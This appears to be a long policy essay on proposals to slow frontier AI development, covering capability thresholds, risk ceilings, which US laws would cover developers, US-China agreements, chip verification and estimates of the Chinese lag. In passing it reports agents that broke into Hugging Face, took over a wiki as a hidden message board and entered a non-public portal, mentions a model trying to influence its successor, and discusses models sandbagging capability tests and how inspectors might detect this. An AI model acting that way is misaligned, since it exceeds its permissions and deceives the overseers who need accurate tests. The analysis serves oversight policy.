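The remaining principle is a limit on capability, which Amodei prefers to a cap on compute, according to Diario TI. Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model beyond a set threshold unless its safety measures had improved to match. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and Amodei gives no values for them. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed staged limits the same day on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would need suitable safeguards before passing each limit.

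A threshold differs from a waiting period because nobody knows in advance how long it will hold a company back. The company may barely notice it if safety research goes well, but could remain below it for years if research goes badly. This is hard to reconcile with a limited budget of time for slowing down. Suppose a leader still cannot meet the safety standard when a Chinese follower is about to catch up. The threshold requires the leader to wait, while Amodei's limit on pacing implies that it should proceed. A law based on both ideas would have to specify which takes priority.

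Lifland and colleagues address that conflict with a ceiling on risk, the proposal they consider best in principle. Several outside organisations, each with employee-level access, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a fixed limit.

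Their example is a ceiling of 1% risk per month for each company. If three companies each ran that risk every month for a year and a half, the total risk would be about 40%, the level the authors supposed regulation could achieve while the United States stayed ahead of China. They admit that this ceiling is enormously high, and note that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. They based the ceiling on what the lead permits, and would adjust it if China adopted similar rules or accelerated.

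A risk ceiling rewards a company for making its work safer as well as for slowing down. The company might choose a less efficient design that humans can monitor more easily, or withdraw a model caught trying to influence its successor. If it could show that the next step was safe, it could proceed quickly. But the ceiling depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors for lower risk estimates, and a government could use inflated estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are a cruder measure, but auditors can check them against records, which makes favouritism easier to detect.

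### Why a slowdown may cost less than it seems

Theft can erase a lead much faster than a slowdown can, but the catch-up model accounts only for the slowdown. A follower that steals a model's weights gets the finished system without having to develop it, and Lifland and colleagues judge American companies far from secure against attackers with the resources of a state. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, calls a lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight. A slowdown would give companies time to improve their security before they had models whose theft would be disastrous.

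A variation on the earlier example shows how a slower leader could end up further ahead. As before, the lead is six months, a is 0.5 and the dangerous level is 12 months away. Suppose the company needs 18 months to make its models secure, and a foreign intelligence service will steal any dangerous model the company builds before then. At full speed, the company builds the system in month 12 but loses its lead almost immediately, because the follower gets a copy. At two-thirds speed, the company finishes in month 18 with its security in place. The follower then needs until about month 22 to build its own system, which leaves the company with a lead of more than three months.

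The example assumes that the thieves would succeed, that the follower could run what they stole, and that the company would use the time to improve its security. If security work stalled, the company would use up its lead and the model would be just as easy to steal. So the argument supports slowing down alongside a security programme.

Parrack also argues that slower, more careful development may avoid setbacks, and suggests that it might then match or even beat a sprint. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, its agents had taken over a German software wiki to use as a message board and entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents.

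That is possible in principle. A company that races but loses two months of every twelve to emergencies makes only ten months of progress a year, and a rival that never stops can match it at five-sixths of the speed. But OpenAI is one company, and nobody has shown that a slower pace would have prevented those incidents. Cancelling a release also sets a developer back less than cancelling a training run, because the developer keeps the model and what it learned from building it. Setbacks are a good reason to think that slowing down loses somewhat less ground than the model implies, but not that it loses none. Parrack puts more weight on America's advantage in compute, about nine to one over China, than on its lead of a few months.

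### Whether Washington would ever spend the lead

A lead lets a country slow down only if it is willing to give up some of that lead, and Qian doubts that the United States ever will be. People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the country further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. Since none of them could say how large a lead would be enough, Qian infers from American policy that the unspoken answer is "the larger, the better". One way to enlarge the lead is to advance American AI through recursive self-improvement, the process that pacing aims to slow.

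Qian attributes this to anxiety about China that measurements of AI capability do not settle. Even when the ECI puts Chinese models months behind, people point to other supposed advantages:

- Talent. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of those at their American counterparts.
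- Electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and abundant power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- Data. People expect Chinese surveillance to provide valuable training material. But Chinese and American developers learn mostly from the same, largely Western, internet, and raw data does little for the specialised later stages of training.

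Commentators also cite China's success in selling AI products, spreading them through the economy and getting people to use its open-weight models. Qian replies that many of these advantages, where they are real, are not critical to progress at the frontier. But these advantages still make politicians feel that the lead in capability is the one advantage they must not lose.

To reassure those politicians, Amodei would combine a slowdown with measures against China. These would include controls on chip exports and limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI. Mowshowitz also supports the three bills that Amodei endorses on the subject, and agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If Qian is right, though, such measures could enlarge the lead without making anyone more willing to use it to slow down.

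Qian's evidence is mainly conversations and a reading of public debate, but President Trump's response to Amodei fits Qian's diagnosis well. The Trump administration's 2026 restrictions on finished American models are weak evidence of whether Washington would accept slower development. A better answer to Qian may be to agree on the terms of a slowdown beforehand. A statute could specify how large a lead permits a slowdown and how small a lead ends it, which would at least force legislators to choose specific thresholds.

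### Whether anyone can measure the frontier

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, objected on a ChinaTalk podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. Some supporters of a slowdown concede the difficulty. Mowshowitz quotes one who had "no idea" how to measure a speed limit.

Part of the trouble is that pacing means a company goes slower than it otherwise would, and nobody can observe how fast it would have gone. But some of the proposed rules do not require knowing that speed or locating the frontier precisely.

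| Rule | What it slows | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of compute for customers | Training and experiments | How each company uses its compute |
| Minimum share for published safety research | Training and experiments | Whether the company published the work |
| Nine-month rule | AI's contribution to AI research | The model's age, and which work counts as AI research |
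| Wait of 60 to 90 days | AI's contribution to AI research | The same, and whether the model is much more capable than its predecessor |
| Capability thresholds | Training or deployment beyond a set level | The model's capability and the quality of its safeguards |
| Risk ceiling | Whatever creates the most risk | The probability of a catastrophe |

Lambert's objection is therefore strongest against capability thresholds and risk ceilings. Auditors could enforce a compute share without judging where the frontier lies, though they would need capability tests to tell whether it was slowing progress enough. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the ECI for this, with some private benchmarks so that companies cannot prepare for every test. A company might still train its models to do badly on the tests on purpose (sandbagging). Lifland and colleagues think inspectors could probably expose this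 by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of it.

Pachocki of OpenAI suggested another measure in November 2026. Companies would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the loss measures its prediction error. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the loss trend for Anthropic's models. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing limits on it.

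Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. That omission has become more serious as companies have shifted compute from pretraining to later training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while the share for later training rose from about 5% to 55%. A limit on loss alone would leave companies free to keep improving their models through later training.

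A government that uses the lead to decide how much to slow down also has to measure how far behind the followers are. In the example with a = 0.5 and a leader at half speed, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month. If officials believe the lead is six months when it is really four, they will think the follower needs 24 months to catch up when it needs only 16. But because the lead shrinks slowly, they have time to correct the mistake. It would shrink by only about three weeks between quarterly reviews, unless the follower stole a model or made a breakthrough.

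## The view that a slowdown must bind the followers too

Under the replacement argument, the followers' speed is a reason for the leaders not to slow down, while Amodei treats it as a limit on how much they can. Lifland and others want the followers to slow down too. They think making very powerful AI safe will take many years, so a slowdown that has to end when a follower catches up would end long before the work was done.

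For American followers, that takes a law that covers them. For Chinese ones, it probably takes an agreement between the two governments.

### Which companies a law would cover

The main laws on frontier AI cover safety plans, testing and incident reports, not the speed of development. But they also define which developers they apply to, and legislators writing a pacing law would probably borrow those definitions.

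Most of the definitions start from training compute, counted in operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the compute figure to matter more than a presumption normally would, because officials have too few staff to evaluate every model and the figure gives them a clear cutoff.

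American rules use 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set that figure, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses the same figure but applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier developers.

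The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and it also has thresholds for revenue and expenditure (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Licensed outside organisations would assess whether each "very large" developer had an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk (King, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*).

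| Law or proposal | What brings a developer or model under it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision based on capability | Law |
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ training operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ training operations, plus revenue and expenditure thresholds | Bill |
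| Amodei's outline | Being a "frontier" company, with capability thresholds that an agency would set | Proposal |

The FRONTIER Act would not limit how fast developers can advance. Its closest provision is a set of emergency powers that would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, notes after a first look that the bill does not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. At the end of November, the bill's drafters were still rewriting it.

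### What each kind of threshold misses

A compute threshold can miss a follower that gets more capability out of each operation, or that distils a leader's model instead of learning everything from raw data. Caputo raises the further problem that lawmakers chose these thresholds before developers shifted so much of their effort from pretraining to later training and to letting models reason for longer before they answer. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning and other later training towards the total, but it doesn't count the compute that a finished model uses while it reasons.

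Revenue is easier to check, but a rule based on it would miss a laboratory that sells nothing. Mowshowitz found this flaw in the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would require companies to be able to shut down a model in a crisis. As drafted, the bill covers models based on the revenue they have already earned, so it would not cover a new model on its first day, which he considers the most dangerous. A company that kept its best model in-house to speed up its own research could stay outside such a rule indefinitely.

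A spending threshold would cover a start-up that had raised billions and sold nothing, but it could miss a follower that obtained a leader's abilities cheaply.

Capability is the most direct measure of danger, but a company can't be certain what a model can do until after training. By then, the company has finished the work that a pacing law is supposed to slow. Regulators could instead forecast a model's capability from its planned compute, but that would bring back some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

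Diario TI reports that Amodei considers self-regulation inadequate because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. His law would cover only frontier companies, but the same reasoning applies equally to a smaller company that can build a dangerous model. He could reply that a small company becomes a frontier company once it can build such a model. Whether the law would then cover it depends on how the law defines the frontier.

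States could cover companies that a federal law left out, if Congress allowed it. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under a summary that Trahan released on 19 November, stronger state laws would stand, an approach that Mowshowitz and Amodei both favour. A state could then set a lower threshold than the federal one. California is home to so many AI companies that its threshold alone would cover a large share of the American followers.

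### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold stays at one figure, such as 10²⁶ operations, while a relative threshold changes with the size of the largest training run anywhere. For example, a relative threshold could cover every developer whose largest run is at least a tenth of that size.

Larkfield is a hypothetical American start-up whose largest training run is one-twentieth the size of the leader's. Both companies triple the size of their largest run every year. The table gives the size of each run in units of 10²⁶ operations.

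| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's largest run | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 |
| Larkfield's largest run | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Fixed threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative threshold | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Does the fixed threshold cover Larkfield? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the relative threshold cover Larkfield? | No | No | No | No |

The fixed threshold covers Larkfield from Year 2, but the relative one never does, because Larkfield stays the same distance behind the leader. Yet in Year 4 Larkfield trains a model with more compute than the leader used in Year 1. If legislators passed the law because they feared models of that size, the relative threshold would let Larkfield build one without supervision.

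The relative threshold does better when the leader slows down. If the law holds the leader's training runs at their Year 1 size, the relative threshold stays at 1, and Larkfield crosses it in Year 2, just as it would cross the fixed one. A relative threshold can therefore stop a domestic follower from overtaking a leader that has slowed, but it doesn't stop a follower from reaching a dangerous level after the leaders do.

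A fixed threshold covers more companies each year. A company one-tenth of Larkfield's size that grew at the same rate would cross it in Year 4. Developers could reach the capability level the threshold represents even sooner, because improved methods get more from the same compute. Regulators would have more companies to inspect, many of them far from the frontier, and Sacks's charge that regulation protects established companies would be stronger.

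The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds. This would keep the number of covered companies manageable, but an official who raised the thresholds in step with the leaders' training runs would turn a fixed threshold into a relative one. Mowshowitz reports that the first analysis of the bill he saw attacked it because the regulator could move the thresholds, which critics linked to a threat to open-source AI. Trahan's office describes a power to raise them, which would release companies from the rules instead of covering more.

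How early a law needs to cover a follower depends on the law's aim. In the earlier half-speed example, both developers reached the dangerous level in month 24 when the law covered the follower only once it had caught up. If the law covers the follower from month 6, the leader still gets there in month 24, but the follower takes until month 30. Earlier coverage keeps the leader in front and gives inspectors longer to examine the follower before its models become dangerous, but it doesn't further delay the first dangerous system.

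A law could combine the two kinds of threshold by covering any company that either exceeds a fixed level of capability or comes close to the leader, but it would not bind developers in other countries, such as one in Hangzhou.

### Why a national lead may be too short

In his December reply to Amodei, Lifland wrote that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research. He didn't say how many years they would need. Suppose, for illustration, it is ten.

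In the catch-up model, a leader can create a delay of at most L/a without losing first place, where L is its lead and a is the fraction of their speed that followers would keep if the leader stopped. For a six-month lead to allow a ten-year delay, a would have to be 0.05, which means that 95% of Chinese developers' speed would have to come from the leaders' progress. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that a is closer to one-half, in which case a ten-year delay would require a five-year lead.

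Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would provide far less. Lifland modelled it on the generous assumptions that it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In the model, the median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research and about three and a half to five months for AI able to do nearly all white-collar work, though the ranges were very wide.

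If a slowdown binds the follower too, the size of the lead no longer limits how long the slowdown can delay the dangerous level of AI. Suppose the leader is 12 months from that level and the follower is six months behind. If both slow to a tenth of their old speed, the leader needs ten years to reach it and the follower needs fifteen. The leader also stays ahead, because the follower now needs five years to cover what was a six-month gap.

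The evidence for this view supports going beyond a national slowdown much better than it supports dismissing one, and Lifland doesn't think a slowdown by the leaders alone is pointless. In his group's illustrative figures, good domestic regulation reduces the risk of an AI takeover by a very large amount, though the remaining risk is still unacceptable. Lifland and colleagues also think that China might adopt similar rules without being asked, because its government wants AI to be safe too. Even if it didn't, the experience of domestic regulation would be useful when a treaty became possible.

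Lifland would open negotiations with an American pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. With a six-month lead and a = 0.5, a full halt shrinks the lead by half a month every month, so six months of talks would use up half of it. China would also get some of what it might want from a deal before signing anything. But Chinese officials who suspect a trick would see American companies actually stop, which is more persuasive than a speech. If the talks failed, Lifland would also try to slow China down by other means.

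### What an agreement would contain

One of the two possible agreements Lifland mentions is Plan A of *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published shortly before its domestic proposals. Under this plan, the United States, China and other countries would set the pace of AI development together and publish all AI research. Publication would let each side see what the other was doing and remove much of a company's reason to look for secret advances.

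Lifland and colleagues estimate that an international agreement could provide years, and potentially decades, of extra time. That time would also allow more careful rules. Regulators could begin with simple limits on compute and spend several years learning to assess the risk of each new step before relying on those assessments. A national slowdown might end before regulators had learned to make them.

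The other agreement is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states with much stricter limits than Plan A's:

- States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and developers would have to declare and accept monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.
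- States would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. Work on training powerful models with far less compute does both.
- Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. The treaty would therefore forbid some training runs that fall below both laws' thresholds. People could keep using existing AI models, but developers could not build anything like the current frontier models again. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it when it was written, but they concede that the political will did not exist and that better methods of developing AI could weaken it.

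Both agreements are harder to reach than a national law. Congress can act alone, but a treaty needs at least two governments to accept the same limits and inspectors. Lifland and colleagues point out that even choosing the auditors would be harder for the United States and China together than for the United States alone.

### Checking for hidden chips

Lifland and colleagues think their proposed auditors would be enough to enforce the rules within one country. Software could provide further checks. Some chips can sign a record of which program they have run, and a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data involved. A company would find it hard to defeat these checks without physically tampering with its own data centres.

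A government is much better placed to tamper. It controls access to the buildings, and its intelligence services could interfere with chips before anyone installed them. For an international agreement, Lifland and colleagues therefore want checks built into hardware. One example is a network tap, a device that records the traffic on the cables between machines. Thousands of chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, whereas chips answering customers' questions mostly do not, so the traffic helps show which kind of work is under way. Another is refitting data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones.

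This verification equipment isn't ready. Lifland and colleagues warn that if governments reached an agreement before it was ready, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a while, since neither could otherwise be sure what the other's chips were doing. Such a shutdown would also cut off most customers, so early work on verification could make an agreement much less disruptive.

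Inspectors can only monitor the chips they know about. Lifland and colleagues call the rest "dark compute", and it becomes more dangerous as the legal limits become stricter. Suppose an agreement lets each country use 10% of its declared compute to make models more capable. A secret site with one-tenth as many chips as a country has declared would double that country's research compute. If the limit is 1%, a site with one-hundredth as many chips would do the same. A strict agreement therefore needs a more complete count of the world's chips than a lenient one.

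The best reply is to keep the number of unknown chips small from the start. Lifland and colleagues want governments to act now, because inspectors may later have to find any chip sold before a register exists. A large secret data centre also needs a lot of electricity and many staff, any of whom might talk. Inspectors could reasonably hope to find a site big enough to train a frontier model from scratch, but much smaller sites might be enough to improve an existing model or test new ideas.

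### If the agreement collapses

An agreement that restricts AI research but not chips leaves more and more computing power available for a sudden sprint. Lifland and colleagues compare this computing power to dry tinder and fear that AI could advance extremely fast once the agreement ended.

Suppose a country uses 60% of its AI compute to develop new models, and an agreement cuts this to 10%. The country's total compute still doubles every year for three years, mostly to serve customers. If the agreement then ends and the country returns to 60%, its research compute rises sixfold almost at once, to eight times what it was before the agreement. Without an agreement, it would have reached the same level gradually, with more time to notice problems.

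The possibility of a sprint also makes an agreement less stable. Each government knows that the first to leave gains a head start, so a rumour that the other is about to leave could make it leave first. If the United States still had nine times as much compute as China, as Parrack estimates, China would have more to fear from the agreement collapsing and more reason to prepare for that in secret.

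*AI 2040* responds with "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Under this proposal, a country that broke the agreement would lose its chips and so gain nothing from a sprint. But nobody can destroy chips whose location is unknown, so hidden data centres would undermine this deterrent as well as the inspections. A threat to destroy data centres could also start a conflict by mistake, especially if either side misread an accident as a violation.

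Governments could reduce the danger more simply by limiting how many new chips they install while the agreement lasts. That would slow their economic growth, because the same chips serve customers. If the agreement collapsed, researchers would keep whatever they had learned about alignment, and after ten years of work they might be able to make even a sprint safer than today's race. An agreement that collapsed after a year would offer much less in return for the risk.

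### China's suspicion of pacing

The state-run newspaper China Daily said the American companies' support for pacing was partly an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance". It also accused them of seeking favourable policies at home and trying to keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily compared their proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list.

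This is almost the reverse of Trump's complaint that a slowdown would give away America's lead. Each complaint is about a different part of Amodei's plan. The slowdown would tend to narrow the gap because American companies would advance more slowly, while the accompanying export controls and measures against distillation would tend to widen it. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so Chinese officials have good reason to think that his plan would keep their companies behind, though that doesn't show that his concern about safety is insincere.

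An equal slowdown would not remove the grievance. In the example where both developers slow to a tenth of their speed, China's six-month lag becomes five years. A Chinese negotiator could fairly describe such a deal as a promise to stay in second place, and would probably want something in return, such as access to better chips. But those chips would help Chinese companies catch up if the deal collapsed, so Washington would be reluctant to allow the sale. In principle, the two governments could agree on limits that let China catch up slowly, though few American politicians would vote for that.

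Chinese institutions acknowledge the risks. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards agency, working with the internet regulator, has said that AI development needs monitoring because the technology may go beyond human control. China Daily wrote that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to continue talks on AI with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance. A UN process would give China's partners a voice, but it would probably be much slower than a bilateral deal, and speed matters if AI is about to automate AI research.

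### Where the US-China talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and their governments announced a continuing dialogue on the benefits and risks of AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' accounts, which differ slightly. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange by November. The Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November.

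Describing the American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be useful for pacing, because two governments can't enforce a common limit on capability unless they measure capability the same way. The incident channel, which Amodei welcomed, is a more modest step, because it would help after an event like the attack on Hugging Face but wouldn't make such an event less likely.

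Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not take major military action unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a broader Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

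None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI, and the two countries kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump said in Shenzhen that AI needed watching, but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out anything like Plan A while he is president.

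Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but they may not make progress on AI. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to begin with farm trade and build trust, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

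## How far behind the followers are, and how much they depend on the leaders

As long as no agreement slows Chinese developers, the effect of an American slowdown depends mainly on two quantities in the catch-up model: *L*, the leader's lead, and *a*, the share of its speed that a follower would keep if the leader stopped. Researchers have measured *L* in several ways, but nobody has measured *a* directly, so estimates of it come from evidence about compute and distillation.

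### Open models against closed ones

Some measurements of the gap compare the best open-weight model with the best closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. Others compare the best Chinese model with the best American one. These gaps are different, since some American companies publish weights and some Chinese companies don't. People often treat them as the same because most leading open models are Chinese.

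Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones on the ECI by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag, 4.4 months, using a different kind of test. The research organisation METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that the best closed model's time horizon was 1.74 times that of the best open one. Closed models double their time horizon every 5.5 months, so this gap equals 4.4 months of their progress.

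Mozilla also found that open models double their time horizon faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection is tentative because it relies on what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction and assumes that the gap closes steadily.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between leaders and followers widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, such as models that reason before they answer, and other companies then work out how it did so and catch up, until the next advance. They divide the history of language models into three such eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Three eras are limited evidence for a trend, but if the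 gap does move in cycles, a slowdown that postponed the leaders' next big advance would give the followers time to finish copying the last one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a follower releases something better, so the result depends on when it is measured.

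Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. By this measure, it is about three months behind the leading Chinese open-weight model. In Raschka's figures for earlier releases, the lag does not shrink steadily: it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

### Chinese models against American ones

The best-known estimate of the Chinese lag also comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is consistent with the four-month lag for open models, which covers only 2026. When the best open model is Chinese, the Chinese lag cannot be longer than the open lag on the same index, so Raschka's 93 days is also an upper limit on the Chinese lag on his index that day.

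Most other estimates are close to Epoch's average or a little below it. DeepSeek wrote that its V4 model trailed the best models by about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites a joint American and British government assessment that put Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, although Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models. The governments' figure covers only hacking and related skills, but many supporters of pacing worry about those skills most.

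| Source | What it compares | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | ECI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models | Trends fitted to METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo and closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
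| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | ECI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 and the best models | The company's own assessment | 3 to 6 months |
| US and UK governments | Kimi K3 and American models | Cyber capabilities only | About 6 months |

The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months because Chinese companies have lost access to rented chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to distil. The article also cites an Epoch report that put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. That looks like a bigger gap than Raschka's three months, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed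 the index's tests, and Chinese models do worse on some of the new ones. The nine-month figure is a projection, and Raschka's count is the more recent direct evidence about the best Chinese model.

### Why release dates can mislead

All the dated comparisons start from the day a model became public. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally capable one in October. The releases are six months apart, but the Chinese company finished nine months later. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven-month figure for this reason.

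For drafting, though, the public date is often the right one, because a follower can't distil a model until it can use it. The follower in this example had nothing to copy until April, and then needed six months. The private date is the right one for judging who would reach a dangerous level of capability first.

Another difficulty is that Epoch and Raschka measure how long ago the leaders had what the followers have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the followers will need to reach what the leaders have now. The catch-up model needs the forward-looking figure, which nobody can know until the followers get there.

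A lag measured by looking backward can differ a lot from the time a developer needs to make the same gain, because companies release models in jumps. Epoch compares the average gap between open and closed models, 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models in August 2025 and April 2026, so it took about eight months to make a gain that Epoch's backward-looking method counts as four months.

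Scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3.2 an ECI of 144.6, with a range from about 141 to 147. If 8 points correspond to four to eight months, that six-point range corresponds to three to six months, so a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag means little.

For general capability, a reasonable value of L is between five and nine months, allowing for some private lead. L is probably lower for agentic coding, where ChinaTalk finds Chinese models closest to American ones.

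### The channels of drafting

Chinese developers have kept up despite having far less compute, partly by drawing on the leaders' work. The most discussed way of doing this is distillation, in which a follower opens accounts with a leading company, collects answers from that company's model to many prompts, and trains its own model on them.

Distillation takes little compute because the leader has already done the trial and error. Frontier companies have no better model to learn from, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A follower can train directly on the leader's successful attempts.

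A follower still needs chips to distill a leader's model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, explains that the quality of a distilled model depends on both the outputs the follower obtains and the compute it has for training. The distilled model may also lack the original's safety measures.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls the gains from distillation "very jagged", meaning that they vary between skills. A developer that has no training process of its own for a skill can improve very quickly with a little data from the best model. But much distillation is duller work, such as using a language model to clean and refine data the developer already has.

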